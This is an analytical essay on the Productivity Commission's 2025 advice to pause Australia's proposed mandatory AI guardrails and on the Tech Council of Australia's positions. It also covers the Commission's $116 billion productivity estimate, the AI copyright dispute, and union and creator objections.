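# The Tech Council of Australia and the Productivity Commission's 2025 advice to pause mandatory AI guardrails

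## The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails and the Tech Council's first response

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended that the government pause its work on mandatory guardrails, ten proposed legal duties for organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence. The Commission wanted AI-specific laws to be "a last resort", and by 20 August Startup Daily had reported moves within the government to drop the idea of a dedicated AI Act, in *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). The government had proposed the duties eleven months earlier, after concluding that existing law was inadequate.

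The Productivity Commission is a statutory body that researches economic questions and publishes advice. It cannot make law, and ministers may ignore its recommendations. The Tech Council of Australia is the tech sector's peak body, the Australian term for an association that represents an industry to government. In *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, the Council said it had over 160 member companies, including firms that build and deploy AI and venture capital funds that invest in it. Atlassian, Canva and Telstra were members, according to Swan (2024), in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, a Sydney Morning Herald report. Google and Microsoft were also members, according to InnovationAus's *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. Kate Pounder was chief executive in 2023, and Damian Kassabgi had taken over by October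 2024. In August 2025 the Council's chair took part in the Economic Reform Roundtable, the Treasurer's three-day meeting on economic policy.

### What the government proposed

The guardrails grew out of a mid-2023 consultation that drew 510 submissions. In January 2024, ministers concluded from the consultation that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms before they happened, according to a Senate committee in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. On 5 September 2024, the government released its plan for comment in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024).

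The department argued that legislators had written many existing statutes on the assumption that a human makes the decision, and that people may struggle to prove that an opaque system harmed them. It also said that most duties fall on the business that uses an AI system (the "deployer"), with few on the company that builds it (the "developer"), and that most apply only after harm has occurred.

An organisation would have decided whether a use of AI was high-risk by weighing the risk of harm to a person's human rights, to their physical or mental health or safety, to their legal position, to groups (including the collective rights of cultural groups), and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. A sixth principle was the severity and extent of those harms. Nearly any software carries some risk under the first five, so the decision would have depended largely on how many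 people a system could hurt, how badly and how probably. The department set no numerical cut-off. The EU and Canada had instead listed risky settings, such as hiring, credit and policing. The department worried that a list would include harmless uses in those fields, but it asked for views on both approaches.

The paper treated general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, separately. Nobody can predict every use of a model that can do many tasks, so a test based on intended use works badly. The paper is inconsistent about which of these models the guardrails would cover by default. In one place the category includes only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later the government proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The government also asked whether to use a narrower test, such as a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations or the advice of a scientific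 panel. The University of Sydney objected that a blanket default would catch low-risk uses, including several of its own chatbots.

Four of the ten guardrails concerned the AI system itself. Organisations would have had to run a risk management process (guardrail 2), secure the system and track the quality and origin of its data (3), test it before release and monitor it afterwards (4), and make sure that a person could understand it and step in (5). Three others concerned people outside the organisation. Organisations would have had to tell end-users about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content (6), give those affected a way to challenge the result (7), and pass information along the supply chain (8). To show that they complied, they would also have had to publish an accountability process (1), keep records open to outside checking (9) and complete a conformity assessment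 (10), a formal check before launch that a system meets the guardrails.

Take a tool that reads CVs and decides who is suitable for a job. The department classed this as high-risk because it can cost a person work and can discriminate against whole groups; Amazon had already scrapped a hiring program that favoured men. (Software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance data would probably have escaped.) Suppose a software company sells such a tool to a retail chain. Before the sale the software company would have had to:

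- publish who is responsible for compliance and how its staff are trained;
- assess the tool against the high-risk principles, and document where its training data came from and what biases it contains;
- test the tool against measures suited to its purpose, which for hiring would surely include fairness between groups;
- design it so that a recruiter can understand, review and reverse its output;
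- write down its limits for the buyer, keep technical records and complete the conformity assessment.

The retailer would have been responsible for what the software company did not control. It would have had to put trained people in charge of the tool, tell applicants that AI had made or informed the decision, and run a complaints process with enough information for a rejected applicant to use it. It would also have had to keep records and report failures to the software company. If it had retrained the tool on its own hiring history, it could have needed a new conformity assessment and might itself have become a developer in law. The department had not decided when retraining would make the retailer a developer, or whether developers could carry out their own assessments or would need a third party or a regulator to do it. It conceded that record keeping could be a major burden, especially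 for smaller firms.

The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the paper. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, had developed it. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, a briefing for its members, lists both sets of guardrails, and the first nine are the same apart from a few words. The tenth mandatory guardrail required a conformity assessment, while the tenth voluntary one asks organisations to engage their stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. A retailer that followed the Standard in full would have done most of what the mandatory version asked, but it would have received no certificate and could have stopped partway without penalty.

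That left the question of which law should carry the duties. The department offered three routes.

| Route | Where the duties would sit | Who would enforce them | Main weakness, on the department's analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Amend existing laws | In each sector's or subject's own law | Existing regulators | Uneven rules; duties before release only where a law already allows for them |
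| 2. Framework legislation | In one new law, with no force until other laws refer to it | Existing regulators, using existing penalties | Developers may stay out of reach |
| 3. A new AI Act | In one new law with force of its own | A new AI regulator, or an existing one with wider powers | Overlap with existing laws; time and money to set up the regulator |

The department did not formally choose an option, but its analysis favoured the Act, which it expected to give the most consistent rules and to cover developers across the economy. To limit overlap, existing sector laws could take precedence where they already met the Act's standard. In the case of the CV tool, amendments to employment or anti-discrimination law could have bound the retailer but, on the department's reasoning, might not have covered the software company.

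### The Council's position from 2023 to October 2024

The Tech Council was already arguing about which laws should govern AI before the government proposed mandatory guardrails. When the government published its discussion paper in 2023, Pounder said in a Council statement that it was "a common misconception that AI in Australia is unregulated", and pointed to privacy, anti-discrimination, consumer, intellectual property and workplace safety law. She also said it was time to discuss whether Australia needed "stronger governance regimes", and welcomed the plan to look for gaps in existing law first.

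The Tech Council of Australia made the argument in full in its October 2023 submission to the New South Wales inquiry. It compared AI to manufacturing, which covers a huge range of products used in nearly every setting, with risks that depend on the setting. Australia has no Manufacturing Act. It has a medicines regulator, food safety authorities and a consumer watchdog, each with expertise in its own field, and the Council saw no reason to treat AI differently. It also argued that a single AI regulator would drain expertise from the existing regulators.

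This works well for a CV tool or a diagnostic device, but less well for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single sector and whose developer may never deal with the regulators of the businesses that build on it. The department also had precedents for regulating a technology separately, since gene technology and nuclear technology both have their own rules.

The Council listed gaps in existing law and policy: regulators had not explained how their laws apply to AI, nobody had settled how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and data suppliers, privacy and copyright law were out of date, and no one coordinated AI policy nationally. It also supported "the need for regulatory safeguards". An appendix described what leading companies already did, including risk assessments before and after release, outside audits, notes on the origin of data and adversarial testing.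 The Council did not object to the practices themselves, many of which appeared a year later in the proposed mandatory guardrails.

The Council took the same position in its submission to the federal consultation. InnovationAus reported that the Council considered new "guardrails and regulations" necessary and said regulators could concentrate on higher-risk uses such as facial recognition, but thought a single Act would be "counter productive". Instead of a single AI regulator, the Council wanted an expert body to advise existing regulators. It warned that adding AI-specific rules to existing law while tightening copyright could push investment offshore.

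The September 2024 proposals paper gave the Tech Council of Australia part of what it wanted, but also raised an option it had warned against. The Council initially responded favourably. In its briefing to members, it supported the release of both the paper and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, calling them "crucial steps" towards a balanced strategy, and welcomed the risk-based approach. The government's announcement, which Scimex republished, cited the Council's estimate that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030.

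The Council was more reserved about the details in its briefing. It preferred options that use "the expertise of well-established regulators", which fits routes 1 and 2, though it named neither. It still had questions about the high-risk principles and their thresholds, whether organisations would assess themselves or someone else would decide, and how enforcement would work. These were fair questions, because the department had not set a threshold or settled who would certify compliance. They were also provisional, because the Council had not yet consulted its members on the paper.

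By the time the consultation closed on 4 October, the Council had taken a firmer position on the legal route. Swan reported that its submission did not support a new overarching AI Act or a single AI regulator. The Council argued that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly" and would probably leave expertise in silos. The department had raised a similar objection to the opposite option, predicting that amending laws one by one would produce "regulatory siloes". The two concerns are compatible, because the Council meant that skilled staff would collect in one agency, while the department meant that rules would diverge across many. In the passages Swan quoted, the Council rejects route 3 but does not choose between the other two.

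The Council opposed an AI Act and a single regulator outright, but conditionally supported regulating high-risk AI by other means. It had accepted the need for safeguards and welcomed the government's risk-based approach, without endorsing the ten guardrails as drafted. It did not ask the government to stop or pause in any of these statements. Still, its objection to the Act was about more than drafting. If the department was right that the other routes might not reach developers, rejecting the Act risked leaving the companies that build AI, some of them Council members, with much lighter duties than the paper proposed.

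Like the Council, Atlassian and the four big banks opposed a standalone Act, Swan reported, while human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted one. The Australian Academy of Science explicitly chose route 3 in *AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024). Reservations about a standalone Act extended beyond industry. SBS, a public broadcaster, told the Senate committee that standalone legislation was not necessarily required, and the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, favoured adapting existing laws first and then regulating any remaining gaps, according to the Parliament of Australia's account. In November 2024, the committee called for dedicated whole-of-economy legislation on high-risk uses, as iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

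The department had cited the Commission's 2023 productivity inquiry in support of a risk-based approach, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors reminded the senators that the Commission had advised against AI rules stricter than those overseas. On 4 October 2024 the Commission lodged *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its own response to the guardrails paper. The response covered how to define high-risk AI and which legal route to choose.

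## The interim report and its case for a pause

In its October 2024 response, the Productivity Commission ruled out the third route, a new AI Act. It expected an Act to overlap with existing regulation, and thought its exact scope would depend on how courts interpreted it. The Commission accepted the other two routes, but advised the government to "wait and see" how general-purpose AI developed before regulating it. It did not ask the government to pause the guardrails until ten months later.

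### From the 2024 papers to the inquiry

Most of the reasoning behind the pause was already in the Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), a set of three research papers. The second paper, on regulation, called many of AI's potential harms "old wine in new bottles", meaning that they were familiar and existing law dealt with them adequately. In one example, taken from the debate over the EU's AI Act, someone might use AI to generate inaudible sounds that encourage truck drivers to drive for too long. Australia already limits truck drivers' hours, so the excessive driving is illegal whatever causes it.

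The paper proposed that governments first ask whether each use of AI makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. For instance, they should compare a self-driving vehicle with a safe human driver, not with a world without crashes. If AI did add to the risk, they would check whether existing law covered it, then whether they could clarify or amend that law, and only then consider new rules. New rules should be technology-neutral where possible, targeting a harm or behaviour whatever the technology. The Commission treated AI-specific rules as a last resort because it expected them to become outdated quickly, and it wanted governments to review any they made about every five years.

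The Commission received a request from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, on 13 December 2024 for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda. This inquiry covered data and digital technology, and its terms of reference do not mention AI. The Commission chose to focus on AI regulation and explained why in its interim report of 5 August 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. The report said that countries disagreed about how to regulate AI, industry wanted more certainty, and other inquiries were covering related subjects such as skills. It also referred to "concerning proposals for the regulation of AI in Australia".

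Stephen King, one of the two commissioners in charge, had also worked on the 2024 papers. But for the guardrails, the industry department had asked how to prevent harm from high-risk AI, while Chalmers now wanted reforms that would measurably raise productivity.

### The three draft recommendations

The interim report made three draft recommendations on AI regulation:

- Draft recommendation 1.1 asked the government to complete, publish and act on its current reviews of gaps in the law as soon as possible, and to begin any missing reviews immediately. Each review, or "gap analysis", should consider how people use AI, how much risk AI adds in a specific use compared with the status quo, and whether existing rules cover that extra risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement. If they do not, the review should consider how to modify them.
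- Draft recommendation 1.2 reserved AI-specific regulation, as a last resort, for uses that meet two criteria: the government cannot adapt existing frameworks sufficiently, and technology-neutral rules are not feasible.
- Draft recommendation 1.3 would apply the mandatory guardrails only where existing frameworks cannot mitigate the harm and new technology-neutral regulation is not possible. The government should pause steps to mandate them until it has completed the gap analyses.

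The Commission was therefore asking for a pause, and left open mandatory guardrails for some uses. The length of the pause is less clear. The Commission recommended waiting until the reviews were "completed", but wrote "complete and implemented" in a heading in the same chapter. If the government also had to amend the laws, the pause could have lasted for years. The Commission named four public reviews. The health department and the medical-devices regulator had finished theirs, the Treasury had not published the results of its review of consumer law, and the fourth was a standing group on copyright with no obvious end point. The Commission wanted further reviews, but did not list them or set a date.

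Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) made this one of their main objections in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They argued that reviewing the whole body of Australian law would be "Herculean" and unnecessary. They preferred a quick review of the areas where AI poses the greatest risk, while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission did want its reviews done urgently, but it also wanted a "comprehensive set" of them, and it is hard to see how it could have had both.

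### Sorting the risks

The case for the pause starts from the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, but AI lets them do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. The Commission concluded that regulation should address this additional risk rather than treat the harms as new.

The nonprofit Gradient Institute challenged this starting point in its submission, *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). It pointed out that the principles in the recommendations would not change if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. Such general principles are fine for older systems such as credit scoring. But the institute argued that the most advanced general-purpose models differ from earlier technologies in three ways: their abilities change unpredictably, people use them for tasks that nobody anticipated,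 and even their developers understand little about how they work inside. A use-by-use review may therefore miss important risks or be out of date when it appears.

The Commission had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. In its 2024 papers it argued that, because many uses and harms of general-purpose AI are still unknown, rules written in advance would either be ineffective or cost more than they were worth. This seems right for harms that courts can compensate and governments can correct later. It is much less convincing for biological attacks and loss of control over AI, which the interim report lists as risks, because the first serious case could be a disaster. Even so, the Gradient Institute's priority was a national scientific body to measure what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, and it did not conclude that Australia needed broad mandatory rules immediately.

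After arguing that most risks are familiar, the Commission divided high-risk uses into three types. Existing law, perhaps with amendments, can control the first type, in which the Commission included privacy problems. New technology-neutral law can control the second, such as sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share any sexual image without consent, whether real or fake. Only the third type, which neither kind of law can control, would need AI-specific rules. The Commission gave no examples of this type because it expected the gap analyses to find them.

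The proposed guardrails did not make these distinctions, and their default for general-purpose models could have covered ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Commission mainly objected that many developers would then have to comply with two sets of rules to achieve the same outcome.

That is true almost by definition wherever existing law is adequate. But the gap analyses still had to establish how often it is adequate, so the Commission did not yet have enough evidence to head one passage "Mandating the guardrails is not necessary". Letting equivalent sector laws take precedence over an AI Act, as the department had suggested, would also have limited the duplication. Sheard, Suzor and colleagues said in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3* that some of the gaps were already known, and that the interim report disregarded many recent findings by regulators, departments and law reform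 bodies.

The Commission called the practices in the guardrails reasonable, said the voluntary version was very useful for smaller businesses, and noted that many larger organisations already did something similar. It had been warier of voluntary codes in early 2024, when it described them as a weak form of regulation that established companies could use to delay direct regulation. The two positions are consistent because the interim report relied on existing law, not the voluntary standard, to compel anyone. But wherever existing law had a gap, companies would have faced only voluntary guardrails during the pause.

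### The medical-devices example

The Commission's best evidence of duplication came from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Its rules also cover software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, such as software that helps to diagnose a disease. The TGA had compared its rules with the ten proposed guardrails and, according to the Commission, found close parallels to all of them. A company that legally sold an AI diagnostic tool would probably have met the guardrails' objectives already. Under the proposal, it would have had to demonstrate compliance twice, with no benefit to patients.

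This is a strong argument for exempting medical devices, or for accepting TGA approval as proof of compliance, but a weaker one about the rest of the economy. The TGA assesses devices before they go on sale, whereas the department complained that most Australian law applies only after harm has occurred. The CV-screening tool from the previous section would be a better test of the Commission's argument.

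The regulator's findings were also more mixed than the example suggests. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described its framework as "largely appropriate", but called for further review of how the law defines the parties responsible for software, how it treats online supply, and who is liable when an AI system does something prohibited. It also found that many AI products in health care had never been assessed, some because they fell outside the definition of a medical device and others because the organisations using them did not realise that the rules applied.

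Digital scribes, which write up a doctor's notes from a consultation, show the problem. Developers say scribes are not medical devices because they only summarise, but users told the TGA that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the doctor has not mentioned. A scribe that does this needs approval, and its supplier may be breaking the law. The Commission could fairly reply that this calls for better enforcement, not another set of rules, but a law that closely matches the guardrails on paper was still failing to reach a widely used product.

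The Commission praised the rigour of the TGA's review and recommended it as a template. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the regulator opened its consultation on 12 September 2024 and posted the outcome on 25 July 2025. This took one regulator with long experience of software more than ten months, and the review ended with plans for more consultation in 2025 and 2026.

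### Business certainty and overseas rules

The department had argued that the guardrails would give businesses more certainty. The Commission expected them to create less, because courts would have to interpret new rules that overlapped with old ones. It also argued that the mere threat of burdensome regulation can discourage investment. The Australian Information Industry Association reported a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails, when they might arrive and who in the supply chain would bear the legal risk.

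The Commission acknowledged that it had little evidence of how much investment Australia had lost. Data on whether Australia lagged in AI were mixed. Australia ranked in the top ten countries for ChatGPT traffic per person, and 49% of Australians in one survey had used AI in the past year, compared with an average of 48% across 21 countries. But demand for AI skills in job advertisements had grown more slowly than the global benchmark. None of these figures isolates the effect of regulation. King was more definite in the Commission's announcement of the report, saying that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve".

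Critics thought the pause would itself create uncertainty. The Australian Computer Society (ACS 2025), which represents technology professionals, supported technology-neutral regulation but said that delay would leave industry "in limbo". Davis and colleagues similarly argued that companies making AI investments that take years to pay off need to know what the rules will be over that period.

The interim report partly addressed this by proposing that the government announce a strong preference for technology-neutral rules within existing frameworks, so that businesses could treat a costly economy-wide AI law as unlikely. The announcement would have reassured companies that mainly feared such a law, but it would not have clarified for MYOB who was liable for what. The government would also have kept AI-specific regulation as an option.

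The Commission also described Australia as a "regulation taker", a country that mostly has to accept rules made elsewhere. Australia imports much of its AI, and Australian developers want to sell overseas, so unusual local requirements could raise costs or lead foreign companies to stay away. The Commission found little international momentum behind laws like the EU's AI Act. Japan's new law had no penalties, Canada's bill had stalled, and most other countries relied on existing frameworks.

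Davis and colleagues agreed that Australia should align with other countries as far as possible, but doubted that foreign rules would protect Australians. Meta, for example, let European users opt out of having their data used to train its AI, but did not offer this to Australians because Australian law did not require it. Small Australian companies with no overseas customers may not have to follow foreign rules at all. A company can easily vary an opt-out by country, but foreign rules about how developers build or test a model are more likely to benefit everyone who uses it. However, the guardrails also covered complaints, disclosure to users and human oversight, which depend much more on the local business that deploys the system.

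### The $116 billion estimate

The report's best-known number was its estimate that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to the economy. The figure is based on AI's effect on multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Published estimates of that effect ranged from a 0.5% to a 13% increase over ten years. The Commission started from the lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and revised two assumptions that it considered too pessimistic.

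Both calculations multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average productivity gain in that share.

| Step | Acemoglu | Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saved on an affected task | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Multifactor productivity gain on an affected task | 11.5% | 16.4% |
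| Total multifactor productivity gain | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The change in the second row matters most, because it triples the result. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of image-recognition tasks at 2022 computing prices. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve systems built for a single firm, which would be profitable for 50% of suitable tasks as computing became cheaper. The other half would involve ready-made products, which would be profitable for 90%, giving an average of 70%.

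The other change raises the gain on each task. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, which accounts for a little over half of costs, so a 21.5% labour saving becomes a productivity gain of about 11.5%. The Commission assumed that half of AI uses save capital as well. For example, if AI helps eight programmers do the work of ten, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space. Averaging the two cases gives a gain of 16.4%.

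The Commission converted the 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity into a labour productivity gain of about 4.3% by dividing it by labour's share of income, 53%. The labour productivity gain is larger because higher multifactor productivity encourages firms to invest in more capital per worker. If population, employment and working hours stayed at current levels, GDP would also rise by 4.3%, or $116 billion.

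The calculation in the report's appendix implies that, after ten years of AI adoption, the economy would produce about $116 billion more each year than it otherwise would. That amount is 4.3% of a single year's GDP of about $2.7 trillion, and comes to $4,300 per person. The Commission described it as extra GDP "over the next decade", though, and Davis and colleagues understandably read it as a ten-year total. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be about $640 billion.

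Davis and colleagues thought the Commission had accepted AI's benefits too readily. They cited high failure rates for corporate AI projects, and a Danish study of 25,000 workers that found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours over two years. These findings are reasons to expect a slow start, but they are weak evidence about the tenth year, and earnings and hours don't measure output. The Commission's estimate is also lower than most of those it reviewed, and is based mainly on experiments with early models, although newer models were producing larger gains. As the Commission acknowledged, the estimate could easily be wrong in either direction.

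A better criticism is that the Commission put a number on AI's benefits but not on its harms. Davis and colleagues suggested that AI could be adding around $500 million a year to Australians' losses from scams, though they reached that figure by attributing a recent rise in losses entirely to AI. They also cited Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. Robodebt used a crude algorithm rather than AI, but it shows how expensive a badly governed automated system can be.

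Neither side's figures show whether the guardrails were worth having. The $116 billion is the estimated value of AI, which the guardrails would not have banned. If the guardrails had reduced that gain by 1%, they would have cost about $1.2 billion a year by the end of the decade. The Commission did not estimate the reduction, and its critics did not estimate how much harm the guardrails would prevent.

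### Continuing the guardrails alongside the reviews

Several critics accepted the gap analyses but saw no need to stop other work while agencies carried them out. ACS wanted "parallel progress". Alex Antic of UNSW Canberra wrote in *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (The Policymaker, 2025) that the analyses should "inform and refine guardrails, not postpone them". The Australian Academy of Science also opposed the pause in its *Submission—Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025).

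Davis and colleagues offered the most detailed alternative, which they presented as a middle course between leaving AI to existing law and copying the EU. The government would update existing laws, preferring technology-neutral reforms as the Commission wanted, but would also pass framework legislation, the second of the department's three routes. This law would define common terms, set out how to assess risk, and require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to reduce it. It would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for the consequences, unless they can show otherwise. Other laws could depart from these defaults where a sector needed different rules, which would deal with much of the duplication in the medical-devices example.

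The Commission had been fairly open to this route in October 2024. It doubted that uniform definitions would help as much as the department hoped, because most businesses using AI would still be subject to several regulators. But it said the government could consider framework legislation if it proved more consistent and easier to amend than changing laws one by one. The interim report's pause covered all three routes, including the two that the Commission had accepted ten months earlier.

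## The Tech Council's campaign and the Economic Reform Roundtable

On 30 July 2025, six days before the Commission recommended the pause, the Tech Council's chair, Scott Farquhar, told the National Press Club in Canberra what the industry wanted from the government. Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian, spoke mainly about data centres, copyright, training and government services, and did not mention the guardrails.

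### What the Council asked for

Farquhar wanted Australia to host data centres for all of South-East Asia, and listed copyright law as the first obstacle. In *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia’s AI future and techno optimism*, an edited text of the speech, Farquhar (2025) called on the attorney-general to amend the Copyright Act "urgently" and consider exceptions for fair use and for text and data mining. These exceptions would let AI companies copy protected works for training without permission. Farquhar said this one change could bring in billions of dollars of foreign investment.

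Farquhar also asked unions to support apprenticeships of six to twelve months for work such as building data centres. He wanted governments to open their services to outside software and use AI to speed up building approvals, and he proposed "digital embassies", where foreign governments would store data in Australia under their own laws.

Farquhar said little about AI regulation. Near the end, Farquhar called current regulations "broadly fit for the AI age" but said uncertainty about future legislation was already deterring international investment. Farquhar did not name the legislation or ask the government to drop it, and promised more recommendations in a white paper before the roundtable.

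In one passage, Farquhar did call for deregulation, urging governments to remove "regulatory barriers to new ways of working" in health, education and defence. The example was a machine that scans the skin and uses AI to tell moles from cancers, made by a company in which Farquhar had invested. The speech did not specify which rules were barriers. If Farquhar meant the rules for approving medical devices, the Council's chair wanted to loosen rules that the Commission would soon cite as a reason the guardrails were unnecessary.

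Less is known about what the Council told the Commission directly. It met the inquiry team and was one of 75 respondents to a questionnaire the Commission released in May 2025. The interim report's chapter on AI cites the Council's response once, as one of five sources on the use of AI for routine office work such as drafting emails.

Searches found no Council statement for or against the pause, whether from Farquhar, from the chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, or in a submission on the interim report, though such a statement may exist. The Council's earlier positions don't show whether it favoured the pause either, because a pause would have held off the AI Act it opposed but also delayed the other ways of regulating high-risk AI, which it had conditionally supported.

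The Tech Council of Australia and the Productivity Commission often held similar positions on the points they both addressed. The Council's entry on gap analyses comes from *Tech Council welcomes discussion on safe and responsible AI*, its 2023 statement on the government's discussion paper.

| Issue | The Council | The Commission in August 2025 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing laws | "Broadly fit for the AI age" (2025) | The starting point for dealing with AI's risks | Match |
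| Gap analyses | Welcomed a search for gaps in 2023; silent in the 2025 speech | Finish current reviews and start any missing ones | Match with the 2023 statement |
| Uncertainty about future law | Already deters foreign investment | Can lead firms to delay investment | Match |
| A new AI Act | Opposed it in 2024; silent in the 2025 speech | AI-specific law only as a last resort | Close |
| Pausing the guardrails | No known statement | Pause until the reviews are complete | Unknown |
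| Copyright | Amend the Act urgently | Asked for views on a possible exception | Same subject, much less commitment |

### The copyright dispute

Training an AI model involves copying large numbers of books, web pages, images and recordings, at least temporarily. Under Australian law this generally requires the copyright holder's permission. Australia's "fair dealing" exceptions cover only listed purposes, such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. The United States has a broader "fair use" rule, under which a use for any purpose can be lawful if it is fair. A text and data mining exception would be narrower than fair use. It would add only the analysis of works by machine, which includes AI training, to Australia's list of purposes.

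The Australian Law Reform Commission had already recommended fair use in 2013, and the Productivity Commission did so in 2016, as Farquhar pointed out. The government indicated in 2017 that it was not inclined to adopt fair use.

Farquhar's best argument was that Australia's strict copyright law lost the country investment without bringing creators any extra money. The law applies only to copying that takes place in Australia, and companies train the large models elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that Australian law alone will make foreign developers pay.

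The claim that Australia was "out of sync with the rest of the world" was only partly accurate. The European Union, Japan and Singapore had relevant copyright exceptions, but Britain's covered only non-commercial research. In the United States, whether AI training counted as fair use depended on the facts of each case.

The Productivity Commission was also much less confident than Farquhar about investment. In the interim report, it asked for views on a text and data mining exception, including whether to limit it to non-commercial uses. It thought an exception was unlikely to affect whether Australians could use large models, and could not tell whether developers would start training them in Australia. It thought research institutions and medical technology firms that build smaller models were more likely to benefit. An exception would not have been a "blank cheque", because the copying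 would still have had to be fair.

Many creators nevertheless treated the question as a proposal. APRA AMCOS, which manages music rights, and a First Nations music office said it showed "a clear preference for weakening copyright protections", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. That overstates the Commission's position, since it also asked about licensing and listed no change as an option. But their suspicion was understandable, because the Commission had even asked how Parliament should write the exception into the Act.

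Farquhar continued the argument on ABC television on 12 August, saying that AI mining of data was "probably illegal under Australian law", The Guardian reported. In the same interview, he said it would be wrong for a company to use Atlassian's intellectual property to compete with Atlassian, but fair to use it for something "transformational", according to Capital Brief. This test helps AI companies less than Farquhar seemed to think. An illustrator could argue that a model trained on illustrators' work competes with them if it produces illustrations for the same customers.

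The opposition included groups that are not usually allies. In a joint submission on behalf of creative workers, ASIG argued that nobody could assess AI's effect on productivity until the use of "stolen intellectual property" was resolved. It wanted transparency, consent and continuing payment. Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp Australia, also defended the Copyright Act in a speech, *Newscorp's Michael Miller on 'the Big Steal'*. Jonathan Harlen, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, said that an exception for "industrial-scale text and data mining would be unprecedented" in Australia.

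Creators' groups could also point to licensing as an alternative. The Copyright Agency, which collects fees for authors and publishers, told the Commission that its annual business licence already allowed staff to put news articles into AI prompts. It was also discussing licences for whole datasets. Licensing could work well for publishers and record companies, which have organisations to negotiate for them, but it is harder to see how it would work for everyone who has posted something on the open web.

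Ministers sided with the creators. The day after the interim report came out, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the government had no plans to change copyright law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese shared the concern about protecting copyright but also wanted AI's productivity gains, according to *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI*. On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception, according to Wijesena and Wong's *3 Key Takeaways from Australia’s Latest AI Copyright Law Reform Announcement*. Farquhar had made the exception his "first ask" less than three months earlier. The government opened consultations on other changes to copyright law instead.

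By its final report in December, the Productivity Commission considered any change to copyright law "premature". A copyright roundtable had taken place in September, and the commission had received more than 700 submissions on the interim report, compared with 121 questionnaire responses and submissions before it. The commission recommended that the government spend three years monitoring licensing for open web material, creators' royalty income and overseas court decisions on the limits of copyright exceptions. If the problems remained, the government could set up an independent review.

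The Commission still agreed with part of Farquhar's diagnosis, that gaps in licensing, especially for open web material, made it harder to train models in Australia than overseas. But it added that if foreign courts interpreted their exceptions narrowly, Australia could become relatively more attractive without changing its law. This is a good reason to wait, though the government had already made its decision. It ruled out the exception again on 15 July 2026, according to Pinsent Masons. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, welcomed the decision for creators but warned that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright and remained at risk.

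### Unions and business

Unions' objections to the Commission's approach went beyond copyright. They wanted a standalone AI Act and protections for jobs, Information Age reported. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for journalists and performers, rejected the pause outright. Its chief executive, Erin Madeley, compared the recommendations to "throwing Australia's creative and media workers under a bus", according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*.

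The union also questioned the purpose of the inquiry. MEAA's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) disputed the assumption that higher productivity automatically "trickles down" to wages. Even if the Commission's growth estimate were right, it would not show how much of the gain workers would receive.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) had complained to a Senate inquiry that employers were introducing AI without consulting workers and using it to monitor them. The Commission replied in its interim report that enterprise agreements and industry awards already require employers to consult staff about major changes likely to affect them significantly. This is a fair example of existing law covering a new technology, but it only partly answers the complaint. An employer can go ahead even if workers object during consultation, and a monitoring tool introduced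 gradually may not count as a major change.

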